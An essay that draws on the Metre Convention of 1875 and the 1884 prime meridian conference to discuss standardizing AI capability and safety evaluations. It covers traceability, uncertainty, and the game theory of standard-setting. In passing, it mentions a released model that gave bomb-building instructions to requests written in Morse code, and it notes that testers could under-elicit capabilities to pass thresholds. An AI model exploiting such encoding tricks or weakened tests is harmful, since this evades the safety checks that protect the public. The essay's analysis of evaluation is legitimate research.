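# What the history of international time and measurement standards teaches about standardizing AI evaluation

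## What a measurement standard is, and what AI evaluators would have to agree on

A measurement standard is a reference that people agree to compare their measurements against. It can be a definition, an object or a written procedure. Most countries keep their standards in a national institute of metrology, the science of measurement, such as Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL). These institutes check their measurements against one another so that a metre in one country matches a metre in another. Governments took more than a century to build this system, and they are still fixing parts of it.

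Governments, AI companies and standards bodies are now attempting something similar for AI evaluation, the structured testing of AI systems. A capability evaluation tests what a system can do, such as find a flaw in a program or plan a laboratory experiment. A safety evaluation tests how the system behaves and what harm it could cause. For instance, it might measure how often the system goes along with a dangerous request. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

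### What there is to agree on

People who want a shared test for AI may have any of six agreements in mind, and countries can reach some without the others.

Most basically, evaluators would have to agree on the quantity they are measuring. Hardly anyone argues about what length is, but people do argue about what AI evaluations should measure. For example, a test of how far a system can help someone carry out a cyberattack could measure its ability to find a flaw in a program, write code that exploits the flaw, or run a whole break-in unaided. These are different skills, and evaluators have to decide which of them they are measuring.

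The numbers also need a unit or a scale. The unit of length is the metre. The *SI unit* page of the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) gives its current definition, which fixes the speed of light in vacuum at exactly 299,792,458 metres per second. A metre is therefore the distance light travels in vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. The cyber test would more likely use the percentage of tasks solved, which means little without the list of tasks.

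A procedure produces a number from the definition. For distances under a kilometre, LNE, the French national laboratory, describes comparing the distance with the wavelength of a laser whose frequency is known very precisely, and correcting for the air. In the cyber test, the procedure covers the wording of the prompts, the software tools the system may use, the number of attempts and the marking. Evaluators call much of this elicitation, meaning the effort to bring out what a system can do.

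A measurement standard also needs someone to hold a reference. According to NPL's *Realising the metre*, Britain's length scale is based on a group of lasers stabilized on iodine vapour, whose frequency NPL knows to a few parts in 10<sup>11</sup>. The AI counterpart is a fixed version of the task set and its answer key, which evaluators must keep out of the training data of the systems they test.

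Laboratories then compare results. National institutes measure the same steel gauge block in turn and publish how far their measurements differ. AI testers can run the same test on the same model in two places, as government institutes have done since 2024.

A legal threshold builds on all of this. A road authority caps the width of a lorry at a fixed number of metres, and a regulator could forbid the release of any AI system that solves more than a certain share of the cyber tasks. Büthe and Mattli (2010) point out in *Standards for global markets* that a standard binds nobody legally until a law or regulation adopts it. The threshold also requires a judgement that no measurement can supply. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) observe in *Reality Check* that benchmarks feed into minimum performance thresholds but rarely define what counts as adequate for a given policy.

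These layers can change separately. According to the BIPM, the metre was defined by a platinum-iridium bar from 1889, by a wavelength of krypton-86 light from 1960, and by the speed of light from 1983. Each new definition kept the metre the same length, within the measurement accuracy of the time, so existing rulers remained usable. But if AI evaluators replace the task set, a score of 60% means something different, because the quantity they are measuring barely exists apart from the test. The early insulin unit had the same problem.

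### Traceability and uncertainty

Traceability allows a measurement result to be trusted abroad. *Metrological traceability*, an entry in the international vocabulary kept by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, defines a result as traceable when a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" links it to a reference and each calibration contributes to the stated uncertainty. For example, a builder's tape is traceable to a factory's reference tape, then to a laboratory's laser, then to the National Physical Laboratory's iodine lasers, and through them to the definition of the metre.

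JCGM also accepts a measurement procedure or a measurement standard as the reference at the top of the chain, so the reference need not be a constant of nature. *What metrological traceability is and what it is not* (Theodorsson, 2022) lists the certified value of a reference material as another option. AI evaluators have no natural unit of capability to start from, but an agreed task set, run by an agreed procedure, could in principle serve as the reference.

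Measurement uncertainty is the range, stated with the result, within which the true value probably lies. Independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so 0.3 mm at one step and 0.4 mm at the next give 0.5 mm overall. Suppose an AI system solves 60 of 100 cyber tasks. If those tasks are a random sample of the ones that matter, sampling alone gives a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, so the system's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 50% to 70%.

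Sampling is probably the easy part, though. Much of the rest comes from how evaluators set up the test, and the errors do not cancel out. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in the *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, cite a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when someone asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after its release. A failure to bring out a capability doesn't show that the system lacks it, so a capability score is closer to a floor than to a central estimate. (The exception is a test whose questions have leaked into the training data, where the score comes out too high.)

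### The case for an AI metrology

Several groups argued in 2025 that AI evaluation should learn from metrology. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, called the field a "wild-west" of practices whose results nobody can compare, and proposed combining metrology with psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits. Metrology already works for an AI system's hardware, where power use can be traced to physical units, but traits such as deceptiveness have to be inferred from behaviour, much as psychologists infer intelligence from test answers.

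Perrier's most useful point for anyone drafting a standard is that scales differ in the comparisons they support. A leaderboard ranks models, so it shows that model A is better than model B but not by how much. Training time and energy use have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one model used twice as much of either as another. A single capability scale requires a function φ such that φ(A) ≥ φ(B) exactly when A is at least as capable as B, which most evaluators don't have. If A is better at finding flaws and B is better at exploiting them, neither is at least as capable as the other, and no such function exists until someone decides how much each skill counts.

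In the *Singapore Consensus*, Song and colleagues make the more practical point that current methods generally lack standardization, repeatability and precision, and that better metrology would reduce the need for large safety margins. This gives developers as well as regulators a reason to want better measurement, since an imprecise test forces a cautious regulator to set the threshold low.

Schwartz and colleagues, who include NPL staff, also start from metrology, but they think benchmarks miss what happens when people use AI at work or in school, and they want field testing alongside them. If they are right, an early international agreement on a benchmark could produce precise, comparable numbers for the wrong quantity. All of this work laid out a research programme, and an unbroken chain from an AI score to an agreed reference had yet to be built.

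### Two countries and two tests

How much each skill counts is a choice, and countries may choose differently. If two countries each have their own AI test, both gain from settling on one, because a company then tests its model once and each government can read the other's results. By contrast, Büthe and Mattli note that carmakers had to go through at least two sets of crash tests because American and European regulators used different dummies, even after agreeing on a common side-impact dummy in 2004. But each country would rather the shared test were its own, since its staff, software and companies already work with it.

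In the table, country A's payoff comes first and country B's second.

| | B uses A's test | B uses B's test |
|---|---|---|
| A uses A's test | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A uses B's test | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Game theorists call this the "Battle of the Sexes". Mattli and Büthe (2003), in *Setting International Standards*, apply it to product standards, while granting that real standard-setting has more players and more options. Either shared test is stable once chosen, because a country that leaves alone gets 0. Reaching agreement is harder. If neither country knows what the other will do, the balanced strategy is for each to insist on its own test two-thirds of the time. They then choose the same test only four times in nine, and each averages 2/3, which is less than the 1 a country gets when both agree to use the other's test.

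A prisoner's dilemma works differently. Suppose two countries would both be safer if each held back a risky AI system. If both do, each gets 2 points. If only one releases its system, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both release, each gets 1. Whatever the other does, a country gets one point more by releasing, so both release and each gets 1 instead of 2. An agreement to hold back doesn't fix this, because each country still gains by breaking it.

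Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, based his account of international agreements on this difference. He calls an arrangement self-enforcing only if defecting immediately harms the country that defects, without anyone retaliating. Shared measures are mostly self-enforcing. If a manufacturer switches to its own inch, for example, its bolts no longer fit. A safety limit is not self-enforcing, because a country that breaks it suffers only if others notice and respond, so the limit needs monitoring. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, argued that adding more countries harms coordination much less than it harms cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

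The remaining question is whose standard is adopted. Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, studied radio, telecommunications and satellite sensing and attributed the outcomes to power. He found that governments mostly agreed that cooperation would benefit them but fought over which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of arrangements where nobody can gain without someone else losing.

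Büthe and Mattli have evidence that power alone doesn't explain how countries fare in international standard-setting. In 2001 and 2002 they surveyed firms in five industries in the United States and four European countries, and received 1,385 responses. They found that 93% of European respondents, against 52% of Americans, agreed that standards should be developed first and foremost at the international level. Power alone wouldn't predict that gap, because America and Europe were about equally powerful. Büthe and Mattli attribute it to how standard-setting is organized. European countries usually have a single national standards body, which hears of proposals early and takes one position abroad, while several hundred American bodies compete and guard their information. The survey records firms' opinions about standards for products such as chemicals and medical devices, so it is suggestive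 at best for units of measurement or AI tests. It still suggests that a powerful country can lose in standard-setting if it joins late and without a common position.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objects to sorting problems into one game or the other. Countries nearly always have to bargain over which deal to adopt and then enforce it, and the two stages interact. The longer they expect a deal to last, the more each gains from holding out for the better version. His model is a war of attrition, in which both sides go without a deal until one gives in. If they don't settle at once, the expected wait is

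$$T = \frac{x - y}{r\,[\,1 + c_1 + c_2 - (x - y)\,]}$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are what one country gets each year from its better and its worse deal, out of a total of 1. The yearly costs of having no deal are $c_1$ and $c_2$, and $r$ is the rate at which the countries discount future benefits. The table assumes a 2 to 1 split and no costs of disagreement, so $x = 2/3$, $y = 1/3$, and the expected wait $T$ is $1/(2r)$. That is five years at a discount rate of 10% a year and ten years at 5%. These are toy numbers, and real negotiators can usually choose among more than two ways of dividing the benefits. Even so, countries probably have reason to hold out longer over a standard that everyone expects to be permanent.

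AI evaluation probably faces both kinds of problem when a legal threshold depends on a score. Countries that only want comparable scores have little reason to cheat. If a score decides whether a company may release its system, the company has a reason to run the agreed test with less effort, using fewer attempts and weaker tools, and so does a government that wants the company to succeed. Traders have a similar reason to cheat on length, since they gain by selling less cloth than the customer paid for. But an inspector can measure the cloth with a ruler, and it is much harder to check whether testers tried hard enough to bring out a capability.

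### How the historical record can mislead

Nations have made only a handful of serious attempts to agree on a measure, so almost any explanation of success will fit several of them. The famous cases, such as the metre and the Greenwich meridian, are also mostly successes, because proposals that failed in committee left fewer traces. Fearon argues that governments that expect no deal to be enforceable have no reason to negotiate seriously, so the negotiations that historians can study lean toward problems where enforcement was manageable. Those cases will make bargaining look like the main obstacle, which could be wrong for limits on AI.

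Historical cases are better evidence that a mechanism can operate (such as a stubborn minority, or a strong user whose habits spread) than of how often it will. Conditions are also different for AI. A metal bar doesn't change while someone measures it, whereas Perrier notes that AI systems can change with further training, perform differently from one setting to another, and often belong to companies that let outsiders see only the outputs. The platinum-iridium bar defined the metre for 71 years, but some AI benchmarks have become saturated within two years of release. Schwartz and colleagues use "saturation" to mean the point where a higher score no longer reflects a meaningful advance.

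## The Metre Convention of 1875

Seventeen states signed the Metre Convention in Paris on 20 May 1875. They founded the BIPM and turned a French unit of length into an international one. The treaty is still in force, and its members produce more than 98% of world economic output, according to NPL (2025). It is probably the most successful agreement on a shared measure that governments have made, although the signatories never promised to use the metre.

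### A unit taken from the Earth

Before the Revolution, France had, by some estimates, 250,000 different local measures, according to Physics World's *The evolution of the metre* (2025). The reformers of the 1790s wanted to replace them with a unit not tied to any town or country. The politician Talleyrand proposed the length of a pendulum that swings once a second. But because gravity varies with latitude, such a pendulum would be about 5 mm shorter at the equator than at the poles. The French Academy of Sciences instead defined the metre as one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator along the meridian through Paris.

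Nobody could measure the whole distance from the North Pole to the equator. Two astronomers, Delambre and Méchain, spent most of the 1790s surveying the stretch from Dunkirk to Barcelona, roughly a tenth of it. Mathematicians extrapolated the rest, assuming that the Earth is flattened at the poles by one part in 334 (the modern figure is about one in 298). The distance is about 10,002 km, not 10,000 km, so the platinum bar that went into the French National Archives in 1799 is about 0.2 mm shorter than the metre it was supposed to represent.

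The French kept the metre bar and gave up defining the metre by the size of the Earth. By the 1860s several countries had copies of the bar, and lengthening the metre to match a better survey would have made every copy wrong and invited another correction after the next survey. The chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas defended this choice to the diplomats in 1875, in a speech printed in *Documents diplomatiques de la Conférence du Mètre*, the French government's record of the negotiations. He said the founders had always known their survey was inexact, and that the metre's link to the Earth was of no interest to commerce, industry or even science.

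### Exhibitions, geodesists and a war

Dumas traced the demand for common measures to the Great Exhibition of 1851 in London, where visitors couldn't compare prices from different countries without long calculations. Geodesists, the scientists who measure the shape of the Earth, needed more precision. They were joining national surveys across borders, and a small difference between two countries' length standards grew into a large error over hundreds of kilometres. At a meeting in Berlin in 1867, they asked for a new European metre and an international bureau to look after it.

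Two years later the French government, prompted by its Academy of Sciences, invited other countries to join a commission that would build a new international metre. The commission first met in August 1870, a few weeks after France declared war on Prussia. The German delegates stayed away and the others put off the main decisions. The geodesists' request and the French invitation both came before the war, although Physics World traces the bureau to a wish to reconcile France and Germany after it. The war probably had more influence on the bureau's rules than on its origin.

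The full commission met in September 1872. It decided to copy the metre and kilogram in the Archives as they stood, and assigned a French team to make the copies under a permanent committee of twelve. The committee soon found that it had neither the money nor a laboratory to compare the new standards with one another. In October 1873 it told the French government that France should not have to pay for a common project alone, and asked for a conference of diplomats who could commit their countries.

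### The dispute over a permanent bureau

The conference opened on 1 March 1875, and twenty states eventually took part. Their delegates agreed almost at once to make new prototypes (objects that define a unit) and keep them in Paris, but disagreed about what should happen once every country had its copy.

Adolphe Hirsch of Switzerland, Wilhelm Foerster of Germany and Carlos Ibáñez of Spain led the campaign for a permanent scientific laboratory. BIPM's *Charles-Édouard Guillaume* (2020) describes Hirsch as the convention's main architect. Johannes Bosscha of the Netherlands led the opposition, with support from the delegates of Britain, Denmark, Peru, Portugal and Sweden. His group wanted a temporary laboratory to finish the comparisons and then little more than a guarded store.

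Bosscha feared that the bureau would become a scientific authority that got in the way of free research, and that its strict requirements would put countries off the metric system. General Arthur Morin, a Frenchman who also spoke for Portugal, thought it would have too little to do. He ran the Conservatoire des arts et métiers in Paris, which had received only fifteen requests for copies in 27 years. He added that no able scientist would take such monotonous work, that a committee filling its own vacancies would become an oligarchy, and that nobody had shown that a platinum standard changes with age. (He may also have been defending his institution's role.)

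Foerster answered that people who rarely use an instrument make mistakes with it. He recalled that the famous scientists Humboldt and Arago were off by 12 milligrams when they checked the kilogram that served for many years as Prussia's standard. Hirsch described a long bridge in Russia whose builders couldn't use its iron cables because the cable makers and the engineers who placed the piers had measured with slightly different rulers. Both anecdotes come from advocates, but they describe errors that a permanent laboratory could plausibly have caught.

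The dispute was mostly about whether governments should create a standing authority, not about money. Ibáñez pointed out that once the prototypes were finished, the two plans differed by one member of scientific staff, since the permanent plan had a director and an assistant and Bosscha's had only a director.

Britain's delegate, Henry Chisholm, had earlier voted for the bureau and had twice failed to persuade his government to support it. His instructions were to take no part in creating it, and he gave no reason in the minutes. The usual explanation is that ministers didn't want to ask Parliament to fund a foreign institution that promoted a system Britain hadn't adopted.

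Bosscha's group then proposed a compromise with two treaties signed on the same day. All the states would join one to finish the prototypes, and those that wanted a permanent bureau would pay for it under the other. Hirsch objected that nobody could say who would own the prototypes and equipment once the joint work ended. Foerster said his instructions ruled out postponing the permanent arrangement.

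France had stayed neutral, but on 23 March it backed the permanent bureau, against the view of its own general. Sweden had earlier said that it would join only if enough important states did. After the French announcement, the Swedish delegate, Wrède, expected his government to follow, although he personally preferred Bosscha's plan. On 12 April fourteen states backed the permanent bureau, five reserved their position and only the Netherlands still supported the alternative. Three of the five had joined by 20 May.

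This is close to the coordination game described earlier. Sweden cared less about which plan won than about being in the same one as the large countries, so a single announcement could change its position. The delegates settled within twelve weeks, much faster than we would expect from Fearon's model of bargaining over permanent deals. One likely reason is that any state could join later and any member could leave after twelve years, so a government that disliked the result gave up little by letting the others go ahead.

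Britain, Greece and the Netherlands did not join the convention in 1875. Britain joined in 1884 and the Netherlands in 1929. Before Britain joined, some geodesists had suggested that it accept the metre in return for a prime meridian at Greenwich.

### What the members agreed to

The treaty set up an organization with three levels. The BIPM did the measuring, directed by a committee of fourteen people, no two from the same state. The committee answered to the CGPM, which gave every member government one vote and had to meet at least once every six years.

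The committee members were individual experts, and no government had a seat by right. The committee's first members were the twelve elected at the 1872 commission and the two runners-up. The CGPM re-elected half of them at each meeting by secret ballot. The committee's president, its secretary and the bureau's director had to come from three different countries.

An early draft of the convention tied votes to population, so a state with 40 million people would have had 40 votes. The final version gave every state one vote but still charged by population, so Germany paid far more than Switzerland for an equal vote.

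The signatories strictly limited access to the prototypes. The director of the French Archives, the committee's president and the bureau's director each held the key to one of the vault's three locks. The bureau's director could enter only with the committee's permission and with two of its members present. A state that left the convention gave up its share in the prototypes.

France promised to help find a building and to have the bureau recognized as an institution of public utility, a status in French law. That was about all the legal protection the bureau had at first. The phrase "declared neutral" appeared in the first draft but not in the signed treaty. The bureau had no formal agreement on its privileges and immunities in France until 1969.

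Members did not have to use metric units at home, and the regulations set a rate of dues for those that didn't. The bureau divided its budget among members in proportion to their populations, multiplied by 3 where metric units were compulsory, by 2 where they were optional and by 1 elsewhere. If the only members were three states of 10 million people, one of each kind, they would pay 37,500, 25,000 and 12,500 francs towards a budget of 75,000. A country that made the metre compulsory would therefore owe more. The drafters presumably thought that the heaviest users should pay the most.

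The French text of the treaty, the only one the delegates signed, gives its aim as unifying and improving the metric system. Officials in Washington added an English translation, printed in *Convention—Weights and Measures*, that leaves the metric system out of this statement and gives the aim as "international uniformity and precision in standards of weight and measure". The change may have made the treaty easier to accept in a country that had no plan to abandon the foot and the pound. The United States ratified the treaty in May 1878.

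### Fourteen more years for the prototypes

Ibáñez told the delegates in March 1875 that the prototypes would soon be ready, but they were not finished until 1889. The French team had cast its platinum-iridium alloy in 1874, and the new committee rejected it in 1877 because it contained too much iron and ruthenium. The committee had overruled the host country on a technical matter within two years of its creation, which is better evidence of its independence than anything in the treaty. The replacement alloy came from Johnson Matthey, a London firm, although Britain had still not joined the convention.

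The bureau then compared 30 metre bars with one another and did the same with 40 kilogram cylinders. The work was slow and unpleasant. The metre was defined at the temperature of melting ice, and Terry Quinn, a former director of the BIPM, says that many of the early staff fell ill from working in cold, damp laboratories.

The delegates in 1875 knew that no two prototypes would be identical. Dumas had explained that although a workshop can't make two equal kilograms, a laboratory can measure and record the difference between them. Each country's copy therefore came with a certificate stating its offset from the international prototype. The main American kilogram, number 20, was 39 micrograms light, and an American laboratory could correct for this to weigh in true kilograms. This is an early form of the traceability that measurement institutes rely on today.

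At the first CGPM, in September 1889, the member states approved the prototypes and drew lots for the national copies. The lottery prevented quarrels over the best copy, though it hardly mattered which copy a state received, because each came with a certificate stating its measured difference from the international prototype.

### How neutral the metre was

The metre was more French than Dumas's account suggests. He said that the founders took their unit from nature to give it a universal character and to remove any pretext for disagreement. But French astronomers surveyed the chosen meridian, which runs through Paris, and when the natural definition turned out to be wrong, other countries adopted a bar from the French Archives. The bureau stood just outside Paris and published in French, the president of the Paris Academy of Sciences chaired the CGPM, and members paid their dues through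 the French foreign ministry.

Yet Germany accepted all of this four years after defeating France. Under Foerster's instructions, Germany would agree to a bureau in Paris if the French government accepted it "in conditions of perfect neutrality and independence", a requirement that had nothing to do with where the metre came from. Delegates met this condition mainly through rules about who held the keys, who elected the director and who paid. Agreement was also easier because the German states had already chosen the metric system for themselves and made it compulsory by law in 1872, so Germany was bargaining over control of a unit it already used rather than over whose unit to adopt.

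Relying on a single object also created a physical problem. The kilogram was defined as the mass of one cylinder, the prototype, so the cylinder was exactly one kilogram even if it gained or lost material. Between 1988 and 1992 the BIPM compared the prototype with its official copies and with the national kilograms, and found that the copies had become heavier than the prototype by about 50 micrograms on average in a century. Nobody could tell whether the copies had gained mass or the prototype had lost it. In 2014 the BIPM found that the working kilograms it used for routine calibrations had drifted by about 35 micrograms relative to the prototype.

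Hirsch was right that the prototypes would probably change with time, however carefully people kept them. Morin had said that any change would be insignificant, which was true for trade, since 50 micrograms in a kilogram is five parts in 100 million, but not for science. Dumas mentioned that the best balances of 1875 could detect a fortieth of a milligram, or 25 micrograms, so the drift over the next century was about twice the smallest difference they could already detect.

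The CGPM replaced the metre bar first, because light provided a better standard of length. Any well-equipped laboratory can reproduce the light-based definitions of 1960 and 1983 without a visit to Paris. The CGPM did not redefine the kilogram until 2019, when it fixed the Planck constant, a number from quantum physics, at exactly 6.62607015 × 10<sup>−34</sup> joule-seconds. A laboratory can now produce a kilogram with a Kibble balance, which compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force.

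A kilogram defined by a constant belongs to nobody, as Talleyrand had wanted, but laboratories still have to compare their realizations of it and agree on a value. The first independent realizations differed by more than their stated uncertainties allowed, so since 2021 national institutes have based their mass scales on an agreed average of the results, with an uncertainty of about 20 micrograms.

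### The order of events, the cost and the time

Governments agreed on the reference standard and the laboratory before they agreed to use the same units. Some members had made the metre compulsory, some allowed it and some did neither, and a country could join without changing the units used in its shops. Each member got a standard with a known error and a place to have it checked. The treaty also charged the bureau with comparing the metric prototypes with the non-metric standards of other countries, which made the bureau useful to governments that meant to keep their own units.

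The metric system had a core of committed users before the treaty, though. Foerster pointed out that science rather than commerce had so far driven its spread, and Dumas said that physicists and chemists everywhere already worked in kilograms and litres. The BIPM gave these users a better version of something they already wanted, so this case doesn't show whether a shared laboratory could have created that demand from nothing.

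Governments could follow the same order for AI evaluation, setting up a joint laboratory and agreeing on who may see its test questions before any of them makes a test compulsory. The three keys to the kilogram's vault suggest how rivals might guard a secret set of tasks, but the comparison is imperfect because a test question becomes nearly useless once it leaks, while a kilogram can be seen without harm.

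The scheme was cheap. The treaty capped the cost of the building and instruments at 400,000 francs, about £16,000 at the time. Running costs were to start at 75,000 francs a year, could rise to 100,000, and were to fall to 50,000 once the prototypes had been distributed. If the bureau kept to those limits from 1876 to 1889, it cost its members between 1.45 and 1.8 million francs, or roughly £58,000 to £71,000. They paid separately for the prototypes.

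The treaty took less than twelve weeks to negotiate, but twenty years passed between the French invitation of 1869 and the lottery of 1889, and ninety between the Archives bar and its international replacement. A war and a batch of defective metal took up a good deal of that time.

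## The prime meridian conference of 1884

Latitude has a natural zero at the equator, but mapmakers can count longitude from any meridian, a line on the Earth's surface from pole to pole. In October 1884 delegates from 25 countries met in Washington to choose a common zero, the prime meridian. They recommended the one that passes through the observatory at Greenwich, in London. France wanted a line that belonged to no nation, but it lost that vote 21 to 3 and kept Paris time until 1911.

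The International Meridian Conference's *International Conference Held at Washington* (1884) preserves the argument over neutrality almost word for word, because stenographers took down the speeches and the delegates corrected them for publication.

### A dozen zeros at sea

By the 1880s many seafaring nations counted longitude from an observatory of their own. Admiral Rodgers of the United States Navy, who chaired the conference, said that passing ships often compared longitudes by writing figures on a blackboard, and that the different zeros caused confusion and sometimes serious danger. Paris lies about 2.3 degrees east of Greenwich, so a navigator who took a French longitude for a British one would misplace the ship by about 260 km at the equator. The telegraph added to the problem, because undersea cables now linked distant regions with a delay of only seconds while countries still had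 no worldwide agreement on what their times and coordinates meant (Lick Observatory, *1884 International Meridian Conference*).

Sandford Fleming, a Canadian railway engineer in the British delegation, showed the conference how the world's shipping was divided.

| Zero meridian | Ships | Tonnage | Share of tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwich | 37,663 | 14,600,972 | 71.9% |
| Paris | 5,914 | 1,735,083 | 8.5% |
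| Naples | 2,263 | 715,448 | 3.5% |
| Christiania (Oslo) | 2,128 | 695,988 | 3.4% |
| Cadiz | 2,468 | 666,602 | 3.3% |
| Ferro (Canary Islands) | 1,497 | 567,682 | 2.8% |
| All others | 5,764 | 1,330,318 | 6.5% |

### What the railways and the geodesists had already chosen

American towns set their clocks by the sun, and one table from the period listed more than 100 local times. On 18 November 1883 the railways of the United States and Canada replaced them with standard times based on the meridians 75, 90, 105 and 120 degrees west of Greenwich. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so these times are exactly five, six, seven and eight hours behind Greenwich. Charles Dowd published an early plan of this kind in 1870, based on the Washington meridian, and switched to Greenwich two years later.

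William Allen, the secretary of the railways' time convention, sat in the American delegation. He reported that nearly 85% of American cities with more than 10,000 people had adopted the railways' time within a year. Shortly after the delegates voted for Greenwich, he also read out a resolution from railway managers who opposed any prime meridian that would give their 75 and 90 degree meridians fractional longitudes. The resolution came too late to sway that vote directly, but trains in the United States, the host country, had already been running on Greenwich-based time for eleven months.

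At its October 1883 meeting in Rome, the International Geodetic Association decided that a prime meridian had to pass through a first-rank observatory, and found four that qualified, in Paris, Berlin, Greenwich and Washington. One resolution, printed in The Greenwich Meridian's *The adoption of a Prime Meridian*, proposed Greenwich because "it offers the most chances of being generally accepted". Another expressed the hope that Britain would join the Metre Convention if the world accepted Greenwich.

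Adolphe Hirsch, who had led the campaign for the BIPM in 1875, wrote the report behind these resolutions. The French diplomat Albert Lefaivre later told the Washington conference that Hirsch had treated adopting Greenwich as a sacrifice by France and had asked Britain for a similar concession. This was only a loose bargain, since Britain had promised nothing and Lefaivre said he didn't know whether France would have accepted it.

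### Janssen's case for a neutral line

On the second day in Washington, the American delegate Lewis Rutherfurd moved that the conference adopt the Greenwich meridian. The French delegates, Lefaivre and the astronomer Jules Janssen, objected that the conference should first agree on a principle for choosing. Rutherfurd withdrew his motion for the time being, and on 6 October France proposed that the prime meridian should have "absolute neutrality" and cross neither Europe nor America.

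Janssen began with a warning from history. In the seventeenth century Cardinal Richelieu had gathered French and foreign scholars in Paris, and they had placed the zero meridian at Ferro, an island in the Canaries, close to where ancient geographers had put theirs. In 1724 a French expedition measured it as 19 degrees, 55 minutes and 3 seconds west of Paris. The mapmaker Delisle then rounded this to 20 degrees. That moved the line by only about 8 km, but the line now depended on Paris. Janssen called it "the meridian of Paris disguised", and other nations came to see it as French.

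The story is weaker evidence than Janssen thought. By his own account, the English never adopted Ferro, even during the 90 years or so when it was still neutral. They may have objected to a line that a French minister's committee had chosen, or they may have had no reason to change.

His other arguments were better. He said that an observatory needs a very exact position, while a zero meridian for maps only needs a convenient one, and that a line in the ocean would put the change of date far from any large population. France would also bear the cost of a reform that left Britain's charts unchanged. The French navy used about 2,600 charts, more than half of them from original French surveys, and more than 600 sets of sailing instructions, all of which counted longitude from Paris. He added that when France reformed its measures in the 1790s, it had given up its own royal foot instead of offering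 it to the world.

Janssen also doubted that a national meridian would last. He said that sailors used British charts freely, but that an official British zero would attract rivals as soon as British power declined. He predicted that the prime meridian would always be "a crown to which there will be a hundred pretenders". He suggested a line near the Azores or through the Bering Strait.

### What could make a meridian neutral

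Cleveland Abbe, an American delegate from the US Signal Office, replied with the metre. France had meant it to be a neutral measure, he said, but if the English or the Germans had surveyed the Earth for themselves they would have arrived at slightly different lengths. The world was using a French measure and didn't mind. Abbe called a neutral system of longitude "a myth, a fancy, a piece of poetry" until someone could say exactly how to find it. Janssen answered that only the error in the metre was French, and that the Metre Convention would have done well to correct the bar. (Dumas had defended the opposite policy in 1875.)

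Simon Newcomb, an astronomer the conference had invited as an expert, pointed out that the Azores belonged to Portugal. Abbe said the Bering Strait would be neutral only until Russia or America took the other side. Janssen replied that several countries lie on the equator and nobody thinks the equator belongs to them.

These speakers disagreed partly because they had different tests of neutrality. Abbe wanted a result that every country would reach independently, and Newcomb wanted a place that nobody owned. Janssen asked only that geography decide the choice, regardless of any nation's existing practice. The equator passes Abbe's test and Janssen's. No meridian can pass Abbe's because, as the American naval officer William Sampson pointed out, no feature of the Earth distinguishes one meridian from the others. A line in mid-ocean could pass Janssen's, although someone would still have had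 to choose which ocean.

Sampson thought that even this would be an illusion, because surveyors could find a line in the Atlantic only by measuring from a national observatory. John Couch Adams, the director of the Cambridge observatory, agreed and called such a zero a "legal fiction". If the conference put the line 20 degrees west of Paris, he said, it would really be adopting Paris. Janssen had made the same complaint about Ferro.

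Newcomb opposed the French plan, but he didn't accept all of Sampson's reasoning. He explained that surveyors never measure directly from the prime meridian. They measure from a nearby observatory and assume a longitude for it, so a prime meridian in the ocean would be workable. His only question was what anyone would gain from it.

Janssen had a good technical answer to the charge that a neutral meridian would be a national one in disguise. Countries could agree on the differences in longitude between the best-connected observatories and use the list of those differences to define the zero, so no single observatory would have special status. Sampson replied that the line would still depend on some national observatory, which seems wrong if the list gives them all equal status.

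### Who would pay

Sampson's practical argument was harder to rebut. More than 70% of shipping used Greenwich. He estimated that the copper plates for printing charts on that meridian had cost at least ten million dollars, probably 75% of the cost of all such plates in the world. Adams said the conference should choose whatever caused the least total inconvenience, and that one country's trouble would be no smaller because every other country shared it.

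Sampson's 75% was probably too high, judging by other delegates' plate counts. Captain Evans, a former head of the British Admiralty's chart office, said that the Admiralty kept nearly 2,900 plates in use and that private London firms had about 930 more. With France's 2,600, that makes about 6,400 plates, of which about 60% used Greenwich. This is only a rough check, because other countries also had plates, some using Greenwich and some not. Ships using the Paris meridian made up less than a tenth of the world's tonnage, but France owned about 40% of these plates, so Janssen had good reason to complain about who would pay.

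But France would have had to alter the same 2,600 plates for a neutral line near the Azores, and Britain would have had to alter its 3,800 as well. Sir William Thomson, the physicist later known as Lord Kelvin, told the conference that the French had offered to make a greater sacrifice than the one they were refusing. Janssen suggested a cheaper method, in which mapmakers would add a second scale to existing charts and make the full change only when they engraved new ones. The same method would also have made the switch to Greenwich cheaper for France.

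A simple model shows how much the size of the strongest user matters. Suppose that the cost of a change is proportional to the number of users who have to switch, and that the leading standard already has a share $s$ of them. Adopting that standard costs $1 - s$ and adopting a new one costs 1, so the new one is

$$\frac{1}{1 - s}$$

times as expensive. With Greenwich at 72% of tonnage, a neutral meridian would have cost about 3.6 times as much. With the 60% share of plates, it would have cost 2.5 times as much. If Greenwich had served only 30% of users, the ratio would have been about 1.4, and the delegates might well have paid that to bring France in.

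Janssen could reply that a neutral meridian was worth adopting because all nations would sacrifice equally. The Brazilian astronomer Luiz Cruls, whose country had no stake in any particular meridian, made the best version of this argument. He said a common prime meridian was useful only if all the important maritime nations accepted it, and France had made clear that it would not accept a national one. He would have taken the same view if the conference had proposed Paris and Britain had refused. Fleming also worried about acceptance but drew the opposite conclusion. The world already had at least eleven prime meridians, and he feared that governments would ignore a new one and it would become the twelfth.

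I think the conference rejected a neutral meridian mainly because of the cost. Fleming called the idea excellent in theory, and Newcomb accepted that a neutral meridian could work, though he called the French reasons for it sentimental. But few of the 21 countries that voted against it explained their votes, so my explanation relies on what the main speakers said.

The comparison with 1875 supports this view. None of the local measures that the metre replaced had close to 72% of the world's use, and by the time the diplomats met, the metre was already the established unit among scientists. Both conferences adopted the existing standard, and its supporters relied little on the argument from nature.

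### The votes and the metric system

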